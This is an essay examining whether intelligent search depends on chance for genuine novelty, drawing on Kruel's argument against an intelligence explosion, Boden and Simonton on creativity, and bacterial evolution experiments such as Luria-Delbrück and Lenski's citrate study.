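# Can intelligent search find something truly new without relying on chance?

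## What does the claim say, and what do "novelty" and "chance" mean in it?

Search is the process of generating candidate solutions to a problem and testing them. Computer scientists use the word for programs that look for a good chess move or a short delivery route, but it also describes an engineer sketching designs or a chemist testing compounds. Evolution is a search too, and it produces new designs from variations that arise regardless of whether they will help. Philosophers and psychologists have long asked whether a searcher that can reason depends on chance in a similar way. The question also became a practical one when people began to ask how far an artificial intelligence could improve its own design.

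Suppose a woman inherits a locked suitcase from her grandfather, with a four-digit dial and no note of the code. Her *search space* is the set of all candidates she could in principle generate, here the 10,000 codes from 0000 to 9999. The *evaluator* is whatever determines which candidates are good, here the catch, which either opens or doesn't. If she knows nothing about the code and counts up from 0000, she will need about 5,000 tries on average. This is *blind variation*, which means generating candidates with no information about which will succeed. It need not be random, since she tries the codes in a fixed order. If she learns that her grandfather always used a year of the twentieth century, only 100 codes remain and the average falls to about 50. That information makes her variation *sighted*. Variation can be more or less sighted, and a dated wedding photograph might improve hers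 further.

The catch stays shut whether three of the four digits are correct or none are. Many other evaluators score partial success, so a searcher can keep a half-good attempt and vary it further. Evolution by natural selection depends on this. Offspring differ from their parents, partly because errors in copying DNA alter their genes (variation). Some variants survive and reproduce better than others (selection). Their offspring carry the same genes (inheritance), so the next round of variation starts from what has already worked. The search space is the set of possible genomes, and survival and reproduction are the evaluator. The process involves no foresight. As a rule, a mutation does not become more likely because it would benefit the organism.

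### The argument of 2011

In November 2011, Alexander Kruel used the comparison with evolution to argue against the *intelligence explosion* in *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*. The intelligence explosion is the hypothesis that an AI able to improve its own design would become a better designer, which could then improve the design further, and so on in quick succession. The result would be a *superintelligence*, a system that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. Kruel posted his argument under the name XiXiDu on LessWrong, an online forum where many members took the hypothesis seriously. They seemed to him to assume, without argument, that more intelligence brings the next discovery closer.

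His reply starts from a remark by Donald Rumsfeld, then the American defence secretary, who in 2002 separated the things we know we do not know from the things we do not know we do not know. An *unknown unknown* is something a searcher does not know and does not know to look for. Where these are concerned, Kruel saw no difference between evolution and intelligence: "both rely on dumb luck when it comes to genuine novelty". Laid out in steps, the argument runs like this:

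1. Intelligence has real advantages over evolution. It pursues goals, thinks ahead, experiments directly and takes over solutions that other agents have found. It can also jump "fitness gaps", that is, reach designs that natural selection cannot reach because the intermediate steps would harm the organism. How much these advantages are worth depends on what chance actually does in biological evolution.
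2. None of these advantages helps with unknown unknowns. Several inquiries bear on this: whether human discovery is a form of blind trial and error, whether a reasoner ever needs randomness, whether a deterministic process can produce anything new, and whether search towards a goal can find what nobody knew to look for. AI systems that generate and test their own ideas now supply evidence as well.
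3. Major gains in intelligence require the discovery of unknown unknowns. The test here is how machine intelligence has in fact improved, and whether refining known methods could carry it much further.
4. So a superintelligence would still have to wait on luck for its next major gain. Even if everything before this holds, the length of the wait depends on how many attempts the system can make and how good they are.

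Kruel drew a milder conclusion, that the probability of an intelligence explosion is not easily larger than 1 per cent. He backed it with other considerations, including a comparison of intelligence to a searchlight whose reach may grow more slowly than the distance between discoveries, and examples from altruism and flight. The second step of the argument is the weak one. He states it flatly, but in the next paragraph he writes that "we have no idea about the nature of discovery" and asks how much of present knowledge came from luck and how much from deliberate problem-solving. If that is an open question, the second step is a conjecture. The argument is then a better reason to ask people who expect an explosion for evidence than to think that none will happen.

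Readers of Kruel's post, which also goes by the title *Why I am skeptical of an intelligence explosion*, disputed individual steps of its argument. One recalled the suggestion that a sufficiently powerful intelligence could search the whole of design space and so would not need luck. This is right for the suitcase, because a person could try every code in a weekend. But a lock with forty digits has 10^40 codes, and a machine trying a billion billion of them every second would need some 300 trillion years, more than twenty thousand times the present age of the universe. Another reader thought that exhaustive search missed the point of intelligence. Instead of grinding out the ten-billionth digit of pi, an intelligent calculator would work out how to get it on a desktop computer in about a minute. On this view, "dumb luck" is a vaguely accurate label for a process that nobody has examined.

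In the thread under Kruel's post, one reader denied that a leap in intelligence needs an unknown unknown, since evolution arrived at intelligence by trial and error and a machine could use the same method faster. This objection accepts the dependence on luck and disputes only how long the search must take. Another reader rejected the idea that innovation is random noise, because so much of it comes from careful analysis of known physical laws. The thread also contains the observation that innovations cluster where scientists are more numerous, more able and better connected, and have more time. But more scientists would make more discoveries even if discovery were pure chance, because they would make more attempts. Only an effect of ability, with the number of attempts held constant, would count against the second step.

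### New to whom, and outside what

"Genuine novelty" has at least three meanings, and the argument is much stronger on some of them than on others. In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, the British cognitive scientist Margaret Boden defined creativity as the ability to come up with ideas or artefacts that are new, surprising and valuable. She called an idea *psychologically* creative if it is new to the person who has it, and *historically* creative if, so far as anyone knows, nobody has had it before. Her example of psychological creativity is a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* and compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Shakespeare had already made the comparison, but it would be odd to call the girl unimaginative because of that.

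Whether an idea is new to everyone hardly matters for a question about luck in search, because such novelty depends on what other people did and which records survived. Boden (1994), in *Precis of The creative mind*, pointed out that floods, fashions, rivalries and wars all affect which ideas count as historical firsts, so no psychological theory could explain exactly that set. Someone who rediscovers a theorem unaided has to do the same kind of searching as someone who discovers it. A machine's rediscovery of a known result is therefore fair evidence about its powers, provided the result was not already in what its makers gave it.

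The third meaning is the important one. Boden uses the term *conceptual space* for a structured style of thinking, such as the rules of a game, a theory in chemistry or a way of writing sonnets. A person can combine familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when a physicist compares the atom to the solar system. A person can also explore a space and find something nobody had noticed. Noughts and crosses has nothing left to find, but chess has too many possible moves to exhaust, though the number is finite. Finally, a person can transform the space, making possible thoughts that the old rules excluded. Boden compares exploring to driving down an unfamiliar lane that was already on the map, and transforming to re-routing the motorway. In *Computer Models of Creativity*, Boden (2009) held that AI can model all three processes.

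Boden's 1994 account supplies a test for transformation, which is whether the rules that generate the familiar ideas could also have generated the new one. If they could, the idea is merely new, and if they could not, it is radically original. Nobody may ever have uttered a particular sentence about deckchairs on a mountain top, but any competent speaker of English could have produced it, so it is merely new. August Kekulé's ring-shaped benzene molecule was radically original because chemists before 1865 assumed that organic molecules were built on strings of carbon atoms, which ruled out a ring. Non-Euclidean geometry came from dropping Euclid's fifth axiom, and atonal music from Schoenberg's proposal to drop the home key. For the woman with the suitcase, taking a screwdriver to the hinges is radically original because no four-digit code describes it.

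Whether an idea lies outside a space depends on how the searcher describes the problem. Boden's example is Herbert Gelernter's early geometry program, which had to prove that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal. The textbook proof draws a line from the apex to the base. The program instead compared triangle ABC with triangle ACB and found two sides and the angle between them equal, which completed the proof. Pappus, a Greek mathematician of the fourth century, had found the same proof by imagining the triangle lifted off the page, turned over and laid back in its own outline. That was a bold step, because plane geometry has no third dimension. The program handled a triangle as a list of three letters, with no pictures, and found the proof by brute search through the combinations. The proof was well within the crude program's space, even though it was outside a human geometer's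 habits, and Boden did not count the program as creative.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and the founder of LessWrong, proposed a different measure in 2008. He defined a creative surprise as an idea that ranks high in one's preference ordering and low in one's search ordering. The preference ordering ranks candidates by how good they are, and the search ordering is the order in which the searcher would consider them. In his example, an engineer designs vehicles before anyone has thought of the internal combustion engine, and writes the designs in a code that gives likely features short symbols and unlikely ones long symbols. According to information theory, a feature with probability *p* needs a symbol of about log₂(1/*p*) bits, so horses get a short symbol and flammable fluid gets a long one. If the engineer is 99.99 per cent sure that a vehicle should not be on fire, a design that breaks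 this rule needs an extra log₂(10,000), or about 13.3 bits, which rounds up to a 14-bit prefix before the rest of the description. The motor car therefore comes late in the engineer's search ordering, even though it is an excellent vehicle and ranks high in the preference ordering.

Improbability alone does not make a surprise creative. A one-in-a-million quantum event takes a 20-bit message to report, but it solves no problem. Someone who pours petrol into a buggy, lights it and causes an explosion has broken the same rule as the inventor of the motor car, but has not made a working vehicle. Yudkowsky argues, as part of a wider case against noise as a source of creative power, that even the most rule-breaking idea has to satisfy some evaluator.

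His definition makes novelty a matter of degree. A better searcher's two orderings lie closer together, so the same invention may astonish one engineer and seem routine to another. But the definition doesn't account for ideas that are missing from the list. A searcher who keeps going will eventually reach an idea that is low on the list, but a radically original idea in Boden's sense isn't on it, and the woman will never arrive at the hinges by trying more codes. Speed therefore helps a machine reach ideas far down its list, but not absent ones, unless the machine can also revise the list.

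### Four senses of chance

"Chance" also has several meanings. It can mean *true randomness*, an outcome that no prior state of the world determines, as physicists usually take quantum events to be. It can mean *pseudo-randomness*, output that looks patternless but comes from a deterministic procedure, so anyone can reproduce it exactly from the same starting number, or seed. It can mean *blindness to value*, where candidates arise without any information about which will succeed. Or it can mean *luck*, a success that the searcher's knowledge and method did not make likely. People easily mix up these meanings because several of them apply at once in familiar cases such as a throw of dice, but the suitcase example separates them.

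| How the woman searches | Sense of chance present | Why the others are absent |
|---|---|---|
| A letter narrows the code to two years. She lets a radioactive source decide which to try first. | True randomness | No seed can reproduce the order. The letter gives her sight, and success within two tries is certain. |
| She has the same letter, and an app on her phone orders the two years from a fixed seed. | Pseudo-randomness | The seed fixes the order. She has sight, and success is again certain. |
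| She has no information and counts up from 0000 until the catch opens. | Blindness to value | The order is fixed and follows an obvious pattern. With enough patience she cannot fail. |
| She gives her grandparents' wedding year one chance in twenty, more than any other code. She has time for a single try, and it works. | Luck | She chose by reasoning, with no random device, and she picked the best candidate. |

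People tend to miss the last row. Nothing random happened in the woman's search, and her method was as good as her knowledge allowed, but she was still lucky because the odds were nineteen to one against her. Even a perfectly rational searcher can need luck when it doesn't know enough to work out the solution.

Boden made similar distinctions in discussing unpredictability in creative work. A style of thinking leaves many choices open, since several notes may fit a melody and many words rhyme with "moon". Occasionally a throw of dice, a table of random numbers, or just possibly a quantum event in the brain settles such a choice. More often, she thought, the deciding factor is fully determined but has no systematic connection with the style. She described a jazz drummer with Tourette's syndrome whose tics make his sticks strike at unplanned moments. The tics have physical causes but bear no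 relation to the music, so musically they are blind. The drummer is skilled enough to cover for the stray beats, and at his best he builds improvisations on them that he could not have thought of otherwise. Alexander Fleming's mould is a case of luck. Nobody could have foreseen that it would land in his dish, but it excited Fleming because he already knew how useful something that kills bacteria would be.

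How much novelty random changes produce depends heavily on what the programmer lets them change. Boden compared two computer artists of the early 1990s, Karl Sims and William Latham, who both used programs that mutated images at random and let a person choose, by taste, which offspring would breed. Latham's program could alter only the numbers inside the code that drew the image, and every picture visibly resembled its parent. Sims's program could rewrite the code itself, for instance by nesting one function inside another, and some of its pictures seemed unrelated to their parents.

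### Which readings leave the claim open

In the 2011 sentence, "genuine novelty" is easier to define than "dumb luck". Kruel contrasts the discovery of unknown unknowns with improvements "within known conceptual bounds", which puts him close to Boden's radical originality. But he applies the idea of dumb luck to several things. He describes discovery as "random mutations", which suggests blindness. He also suggests that noise in the human brain helps people discover things by distracting them from the path the evidence marks out, which points to some kind of randomness. Finally, he calls Einstein lucky to have lived when earlier discoveries had made the time ripe. This is luck in the ordinary sense, and it doesn't depend on noise in Einstein's brain.

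If the claim is about randomness, a single deterministic procedure that goes beyond its own description of a problem would refute it. Gelernter's program does not quite qualify, because its proof was within its own search space. A program that teaches itself to play chess does not qualify either, because chess is a fixed space, however large. Kruel asked in 2011 why nobody had seen a learning algorithm teach itself chess from the rules alone, and a reader has since replied that now we have.

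If the claim is about blindness, it means that a searcher has no information about which changes to its own assumptions are worth trying. That looks too strong. Boden names two general methods for transforming a space, dropping a constraint and negating one, and a person who can list the assumptions behind a problem can apply both methods to each one. She explains Kekulé's idea of the benzene ring this way. He already associated molecules with snakes, he knew the difference between open and closed curves, and as a chemist he knew that changing which atoms are next to each other was likely to matter. A defender of the claim can answer that this is a reconstruction after the event, and that Kekulé, by his own account, was dozing in front of a fire. The example is also limited because Kekulé knew that strings of carbon did not fit benzene, so he had a question and lacked only the terms needed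 to answer it. A searcher facing an unknown unknown in the full sense lacks the question too, and a method for negating assumptions is less obviously useful to someone who has no reason to suspect that anything is wrong.

On the remaining reading, luck means success against the odds, and evolution and intelligence may both rely on it to very different extents. A woman with one chance in twenty of opening the suitcase needs luck, and so does a woman with one chance in 10,000, but the first is five hundred times as likely to succeed. So we learn little about how long a superintelligence would have to wait from the fact that both processes rely on luck. We also need to know how large the gap between them is. Kruel likewise said the crucial question is how great the performance advantage of intelligence over evolution is.

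## What does chance do in biological evolution?

Copying errors and chemical damage to DNA cause mutations, and biologists don't deny this when they call mutations random. Some kinds of mutation also arise more often than others. DNA has four letters, A, C, G and T, and each can change into any of the other three. One of those three changes (between A and G, or between C and T) is a *transition*, so a third of single-letter mutations would be transitions if every change were equally likely. In the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*, the share is about 54 per cent, according to Sane, Parveen and Agashe (2025), in *Mutation bias alters the distribution of fitness effects of mutations*.

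When biologists call mutations random, they mean that a mutation's usefulness to the organism doesn't make it more likely to occur. A plant does not produce more mutations for drought resistance because the summer is dry, but where and how often mutations happen can still be quite regular.

### A test with bacteria and a virus

In the early 1940s, biologists did not yet know whether bacteria mutate blindly. When a virus attacks a culture of *E. coli*, the cloudy liquid clears within hours as the bacteria die. Often it turns cloudy again because a few resistant bacteria have survived and multiplied, and their descendants are resistant too. Some biologists thought contact with the virus induced the resistance, while others thought a few bacteria had mutated earlier and the virus merely killed the rest.

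*Mutations of Bacteria from Virus Sensitivity to Virus Resistance* (Luria and Delbrück, 1943) showed that these explanations predict different numbers of survivors across a set of identical cultures. If the virus induces resistance, every bacterium has the same small chance of surviving contact. The number of survivors then follows a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for rare, independent events, in which the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) equals the mean. If resistance comes from earlier mutations, the number of survivors depends heavily on when those mutations happened. A bacterium that mutates just before the virus arrives leaves one or two resistant cells, while one that mutates ten divisions earlier leaves about a thousand. Most cultures should therefore contain few resistant cells, and an occasional culture very many. Luria and Delbrück compared this to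 a slot machine, which usually returns less than the player puts in but occasionally pays a jackpot.

Their experiment, now known as the fluctuation test, had four steps:

1. They started a series of separate cultures from 50 to 500 bacteria each, so few that a resistant one was unlikely to be among them.
2. They let each culture grow without the virus until it held at least a hundred million bacteria.
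3. They spread bacteria from each culture on a plate already covered with virus, and counted the resistant colonies that grew.
4. As a control, they took repeated samples from a single culture, to check that the plating itself did not scatter the counts.

| What they plated | Mean number of resistant colonies | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 samples from one culture | 16.7 | 15 |
| One sample from each of 20 cultures | 11.35 | 694 |
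| The whole of each of 87 cultures | 28.6 | 6,431 |

In the control, the variance was close to the mean. Across the 20 separate cultures, it was about sixty times the mean. Eleven samples had no resistant colonies, while one had 107. The larger series is even stronger evidence against induction. With a mean of 28.6 survivors, the Poisson formula gives each culture a chance of e^−28.6, less than one in a trillion, of having none, but 29 of the 87 cultures had none. Luria and Delbrück used that fraction to calculate the mutation rate. If each culture undergoes *m* mutations on average, a share e^−*m* will have none, so a share of one third gives *m* = 1.1. With 240 million bacteria in a culture, the rate is about three mutations per billion bacteria in each round of division.

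In all but one experiment, the counts varied even more than the mutation theory predicted, possibly because bacteria mutate more often while they are growing fast. This discrepancy does not support induction, which predicts far less variation. The choice of bacterium was fortunate. Greenspan and Kukan (2024) point out in *Historical Highlight* that bacteria have other ways of resisting viruses, and that another strain might have given results that were harder to interpret.

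The test showed that these mutations did not depend on the virus, but not that they were truly random. The counts would have looked the same if a pseudo-random procedure had fixed the moment of every mutation in advance.

### Do plants load the dice?

Mutations can occur regardless of what an organism needs and still be more likely in some parts of the genome than in others. *Mutation bias reflects natural selection in Arabidopsis thaliana* (Monroe, Srikant and colleagues, 2022) argues that a small flowering plant has fewer mutations where they would do the most harm. This is difficult to test because selection removes harmful mutations before anyone can count them. The researchers therefore used lines of plants in which a single, randomly chosen seed founded each new generation, so that all but the most damaging mutations survived. They started with 107 lines grown this way for 24 generations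 and added 400 new lines.

Monroe and colleagues found that mutations were 58 per cent rarer within genes than in the DNA nearby, and compared the result to dice loaded against low throws. For essential genes, their paper reports a reduction of 37 per cent in the main text but two-thirds in the abstract. The proposed mechanism is a chemical mark, common in genes, on the proteins that DNA winds around. The mark attracts enzymes that repair DNA.

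Many of the supposed mutations may have been sequencing errors. In *Re-evaluating evidence for adaptive mutation rate variation* (2023), Wang, Ho and colleagues applied conventional filters to 4,322 of them and could confirm only 160, or 3.7 per cent. Sequencing machines often misread a letter next to a long run of identical letters, and when Wang and colleagues simulated only these errors, they reproduced the dip within genes. In the cleaner data they found no significant difference between essential and other genes. The original study also drew on genetic variation among wild plants. In *Population Genetic Considerations Regarding Evidence for Biased Mutation Rates in Arabidopsis thaliana* (2022), Charlesworth and Jensen showed that ordinary selection against harmful mutations could account for the pattern in that variation.

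Monroe, Murray and colleagues (2023), replying to Wang and colleagues, conceded that mutations arising within a single plant's body are hard to identify. They instead analysed more than 10,000 inherited mutations from several independent studies and again found fewer within genes. This difference disappeared in plants that lacked one of the repair proteins. That is the most persuasive part of the reply, because there is no obvious reason for sequencing errors to depend on a plant's repair proteins. It therefore seems likely that genes are partly protected from mutation, though the original percentages are less certain.

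Even at full strength, the effect would leave 42 mutations in a stretch of gene for every 100 in an equal stretch outside. Mutation would be slightly less blind, because a smaller share of changes would break something, but the particular mutation needed to resist a new disease would be no more likely. Monroe and colleagues think the bias itself came from a blind process, natural selection, which favoured plants whose repair enzymes gathered at genes.

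### How small steps get through a huge space

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 kinds. A chain of 100 can have 20^100 different sequences, or about 10^130, while the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. No population could try more than a tiny fraction of these sequences. But only 100 × 19 = 1,900 sequences differ from a given one by a single amino acid, and changing one letter of DNA can produce only some of those. When a single amino acid changes, offspring inherit the other 99 unchanged.

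Whether such small steps help the search depends on the evaluator. If only one sequence worked and all the others were equally useless, like wrong codes on a suitcase lock, inheritance would not help and the search would face all 10^130 sequences. At the opposite extreme, suppose that each position contributed to survival independently. A searcher could then try the 19 alternatives at one position, keep the best amino acid, and move on to the next, finding the best sequence of all in at most 1,900 tests. Blind mutation is less orderly and repeats itself, so it needs more attempts, but a flask holds more than enough bacteria to make them.

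Real proteins lie between these extremes, because the effect of one mutation often depends on which others are present. Geneticists call this *epistasis*. It can leave a protein on a local peak, where any single change makes it worse even though a better version is two changes away. The sequences in between form a *fitness valley*, and natural selection removes organisms with the first change before they can acquire the second.

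In a flask that produces 500 million new bacteria a day, a mutation that occurs at Luria and Delbrück's rate of about three per billion divisions will turn up more than once a day on average. If the first of two such mutations is useful by itself, its carriers multiply until they fill the flask, and the second will soon arise in one of them. If the first is deadly by itself, both have to occur in the same division, which should happen about once in half a million years. By multiplying the carriers of a useful mutation, selection gives the next one hundreds of millions of chances to occur alongside it.

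Some valleys are easier to cross. Bacteria with a mildly harmful mutation may survive long enough to acquire the second one, and in a small population a harmless or slightly harmful change can spread by chance, which biologists call *genetic drift*. The environment may also change so that the intermediate becomes useful. Still, an engineer's advantage over evolution is clearest here, because a bad intermediate draft only has to exist on paper. Kruel granted this advantage when he wrote that intelligence can jump fitness gaps.

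### The bacteria that learned to eat citrate

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski began an experiment that shows how chance affects which novelties appear. He founded twelve populations of *E. coli* from a single strain and kept them in separate flasks under identical conditions. Every day his laboratory moves 1 per cent of each population to fresh liquid, where it grows a hundredfold in about 6.6 generations. Every 500 generations the team freezes samples that it can revive later.

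The liquid contains a little glucose for food and about twelve times as much citrate, which helps the bacteria take up iron. *E. coli* has the enzymes to digest citrate but cannot take it in when oxygen is present. Biologists treat this inability as a defining trait of the species. Before the experiment, researchers had reported only one spontaneous mutant that could take in citrate with oxygen present, as Blount (2011) notes in *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*.

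In most respects the twelve populations evolved alike. All grew faster on glucose, produced larger cells and lost the ability to live on the sugar ribose, and at least three genes changed in every population. But shortly before generation 31,500, after about 15 years, bacteria in one flask began to use citrate. According to National Geographic's *A New Step In Evolution*, these bacteria made up 0.5 per cent of that population at generation 31,500 and 19 per cent about a thousand generations later. After generation 33,000 a stronger form took over and the population grew to several times its former size.

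Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, considered two explanations. The trait might need only one extremely rare mutation, which could have occurred at any time, or it might also depend on earlier mutations. They could test this by reviving bacteria from the frozen samples. If a single rare mutation was enough, bacteria from any generation should be equally likely to produce descendants that eat citrate. If earlier mutations mattered, bacteria from later generations should do so more often.

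The researchers restarted evolution from many points in the flask's history. They found no citrate eaters among 8.4 trillion cells of the original strain, and none among 9 trillion cells descended from 60 samples of the first 15,000 generations. Later samples produced them significantly more often, which implies that at least one enabling mutation had arisen by generation 20,000. If one in 2.8 trillion cells of the original strain had been a citrate eater, the chance of seeing none among 8.4 trillion would have been 5 per cent. The trait was therefore probably thousands of times rarer in that strain than virus resistance was in Luria and Delbrück's cultures.

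The decisive mutation reused existing parts. The bacteria already had a gene for a protein that carries citrate into the cell, but it was inactive when oxygen was present. Blount sequenced 29 genomes and found that a copying error had duplicated a stretch of DNA, which put a copy of this gene next to a switch that works in the presence of oxygen. Further copies then strengthened the trait. One earlier change also seems to have helped. It affected an enzyme called citrate synthase and was useful for growing on acetate, a different food, but became harmful once the bacteria were good at using citrate. This change was a *stepping stone*, an intermediate result that makes a later one reachable without necessarily resembling it.

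Biologists dispute how much of this was chance, partly because they use "contingency" in two ways. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion* (2024) distinguishes an event that is unlikely from one that depends on an earlier event and may be quite likely once that has happened. The citrate trait was contingent in both senses, because it depended on earlier mutations and remained very rare even after they had occurred. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018) report in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* that by 2018 it had still evolved in only one of the twelve populations, and it remained unclear why it had taken so long. Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, mention that no second case appeared in another twenty years, but they have long criticized the weight others place on historical accident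 here. In any case, one population out of twelve is weak evidence of how long such an innovation usually takes.

The replays are more informative about the order in which a search reaches its candidates. In Yudkowsky's terms, citrate use ranked high in the preference ordering from the first day, because citrate was always available, but extremely low in the search ordering. Mutations unrelated to citrate then moved it up the search ordering.

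### Which kind of chance evolution needs

"Dumb luck" describes the citrate eaters better than it describes the virus-resistant bacteria. In both cases, mutations arise whether or not they are useful, but the useful change was rarer relative to the number of attempts in the citrate eaters. A resistance mutation that occurs three times per billion divisions will almost certainly appear within days in a flask of several hundred million cells, which takes no more luck than rolling at least one six in a hundred throws of a die.

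Evolution does not need true randomness. If a computer had used a fixed seed to list every mutation that would occur in Lenski's flasks, selection would work on those mutations just as it works on natural ones, as long as the list included the same variety of changes and had no connection with what the bacteria needed. Programs that evolve designs already rely on lists of this kind.

Evolution would go faster if mutations leaned towards useful ones, but it can manage with mutations uncorrelated with need because selection keeps those that help. If the mutations came from a fixed list generated from a seed, the outcome would still depend on luck in the choice of seed. With one seed, the citrate-eating bacteria would appear in the same flask and the same generation every time anyone repeated the experiment, while with another they might not appear at all.

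## Is human discovery a form of blind trial and error?

A mutation that makes a bacterium resistant to a virus arises whether or not the virus is there, whereas a chemist who wants to treat a disease knows what she is looking for. A puzzle in Plato's dialogue *Meno*, from the fourth century BC, casts doubt on whether this makes her less dependent on luck. Socrates admits that he doesn't know what virtue is and proposes to look for it. Meno asks how he can look for something when he has no idea what it is, and how he would recognise it if he stumbled on it. Socrates restates this as a dilemma in which people cannot search for what they know, because they already have it, or for what they don't know, because they don't know what to look for.

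Socrates answers that the soul already knew everything before birth, and that learning is a kind of remembering. To show this, he asks a slave boy who has never studied geometry to double the area of a square with sides two feet long. The boy first suggests sides of four feet, which give an area of sixteen square feet instead of eight. He then tries three feet, which gives nine. Finally Socrates draws the diagonal of the original square, and the boy agrees that a square built on it has the right area.

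The boy's success has a simpler explanation than a past life. He knew how to work out an area, so he could reject two wrong answers before he had the right one. A searcher can have an evaluator without having a solution, just as the woman with the suitcase will recognise the right code when the catch opens. This solves Meno's puzzle for questions that somebody has already asked, but it does not explain where good candidates come from. The boy learned from his errors that the side was between two and three feet, but he never thought of the diagonal. Nor does it help with unknown unknowns, because a searcher who hasn't asked the question has no evaluator for the answers.

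### Campbell's argument

In 1960 the American psychologist Donald Campbell tried to explain where the candidates come from in *Blind Variation and Selective Retention in Creative Thought as in Other Knowledge Processes*. He thought that every real gain in knowledge, from an animal finding its way round an obstacle to a physicist finding a theory, depends on the same process. His argument has five steps:

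1. To discover something, a searcher has to go beyond what he or she already knows.
2. Past that point, the searcher can't know in advance which candidates will work. Anyone who did would already have the knowledge in question.
3. The searcher must therefore try candidates without knowing whether they will work. This is the blind variation.
4. The searcher tests the candidates and keeps the ones that succeed. This is the selective retention.
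5. People often search more cleverly than this, but they learned their shortcuts through earlier rounds of blind variation and selection.

The second step is hard to deny if "know" means being certain, but a searcher who isn't certain which candidate will work may still know a good deal about which ones are more likely to work. A detective who can't yet name the murderer may have narrowed the suspects to two. Campbell's argument shows that discovery needs trials, some of which may fail, but not that the searcher chooses them without any information.

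The fifth step is Campbell's answer to the detective, which is that her skill is a store of past successes, each of which somebody first had to find by trying. *The Principle of Blind Variation*, a short article that follows Campbell, makes the same point about practical problems, where people usually have some expectation of what will work. The article presents this as a postulate. It may well be true, but it concerns where knowledge came from. Someone who follows a map depends very little on luck, even if the explorers who drew it needed a great deal.

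In Campbell's theory, people generate ideas blindly, but not necessarily at random. *Creativity and Discovery as Blind Variation* (2015), a set of slides on the theory, gives the example of a radar beam that sweeps the sky in a fixed circle. The sweep is regular, but it is blind because the beam follows the same path wherever the aircraft is. Campbell later tried to replace "blind" with "unjustified", which was clearer but never caught on. He did not base the theory on Darwin's work, and his 1960 paper does not cite Darwin. The Scottish philosopher Alexander Bain had published a similar account of invention in 1855, four years before *On the Origin of Species*.

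Some ways of acquiring a good fit involve no blind trials. In *Without Miracles* (1995), the psychologist Gary Cziko, who largely supports Campbell, describes a locksmith who pushes a blank key into a lock and files it wherever the lock leaves marks, so he doesn't have to guess the shape. Cziko therefore thinks Campbell goes too far if he means that every good fit comes from trial and error. He defends the theory for new combinations of parts because, he argues, nobody can predict their properties in advance. One of his examples is the shape into which a chain of amino acids folds. But predictability depends on who is predicting. Google DeepMind has since trained a program called AlphaFold on known protein structures, and it can often predict the shape from the amino acid sequence.

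### A formula for creativity

Campbell never defined either creativity or blindness precisely. The American psychologist Dean Keith Simonton has tried to do both, most recently in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity* (2022). He describes each idea with three numbers between 0 and 1:

- *p* is the idea's initial probability. It is 1 if the idea comes to mind at once and 0 if it comes only after a long delay.
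- *u* is its usefulness, as the person finally judges it.
- *v* is how much the person knew about that usefulness beforehand. It is 0 for complete ignorance, about 0.5 for an educated guess and 1 for full knowledge.

The idea's creativity is then *c* = (1 − *p*) × *u* × (1 − *v*). The first factor measures originality and the last measures surprise. Because Simonton multiplies the three factors, an idea that scores zero on any of them has no creativity.

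Suppose an idea is unlikely to occur to an engineer at first (*p* = 0.1), turns out to be perfectly useful (*u* = 1), and she had almost no reason to expect that (*v* = 0.1). Its creativity is 0.9 × 1 × 0.9 = 0.81. If she had instead seen a similar device work and was nearly sure of success (*v* = 0.9), its creativity would fall to 0.9 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.09, even though she built the same device.

The extreme cases, most of which are Simonton's own examples, show what the formula rewards:

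| Case | *p* | *u* | *v* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A mathematician solves a quadratic equation with the standard formula. | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A modern chemist could explain a reaction by phlogiston, a substance chemists once thought burning released, but knows better. | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A chemist tries a familiar catalyst on a new reaction, and for no reason she knows of, it works. | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
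| A physicist confidently applies an established theory, and the prediction fails. | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Someone plays around at a keyboard, and nothing comes of it. | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Archimedes gets into his bath and suddenly sees how to test whether a crown is pure gold. | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The score *c* measures how far an idea was from what the person would have thought of, and known to be good, at the start, not how lucky the person was. The chemist with the catalyst was lucky, but she scores zero because the catalyst was the first thing she thought of.

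Simonton measures blindness by *v* alone, so an idea is blind to the degree that its usefulness was unknown. His example is James Watson, who was using cardboard models to work out how the four bases of DNA fit together. According to Simonton, Watson knew that one of four possible pairings had to be right, which gives each a *v* of about 0.25. Watson could have narrowed the choice further with Chargaff's rules, which describe the proportions of the bases, but Simonton says he did not use them.

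### Is the theory true by definition?

If *c* includes the factor (1 − *v*), and the other two factors cannot exceed 1, then *c* cannot exceed 1 − *v*. An idea with a creativity of 0.81 can't have a *v* above 0.19, however its creator arrived at it. The claim that highly creative ideas are largely blind therefore follows from the definition, and no observation of inventors could contradict it.

In *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention* (2013), Simonton argued that creativity falls as sightedness (defined as *p* × *u* × *v*) rises. He has illustrated this with a computer simulation of 10,000 imaginary ideas, in which the most sighted ideas were the least creative. But the simulation only plots one formula against another and contains no data about people.

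Simonton concedes that his theory can look like a tautology but replies that it makes predictions. If creators can't tell in advance what will work, they should produce many useless ideas for every good one. Their attempts should not improve steadily, so they should sometimes return to an idea they had set aside. If highly creative people usually got their best idea at the first attempt, the theory would be wrong about them. He thinks a proper test would need a large, representative sample of well-documented creative episodes, because single cases such as the dozen or more drafts of Elizabeth Bishop's poem *One Art* can only illustrate the theory.

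These predictions would rule out perfect foresight, which hardly anyone believes in, but they do much less to distinguish blind search from partly sighted search. A partly sighted searcher whose ideas each have a one-in-five chance of working will still fail four times, on average, before succeeding. To tell how blind someone's search is, we would have to know how many failures to expect from a person with no information, and nobody knows that number for a poem or a theory.

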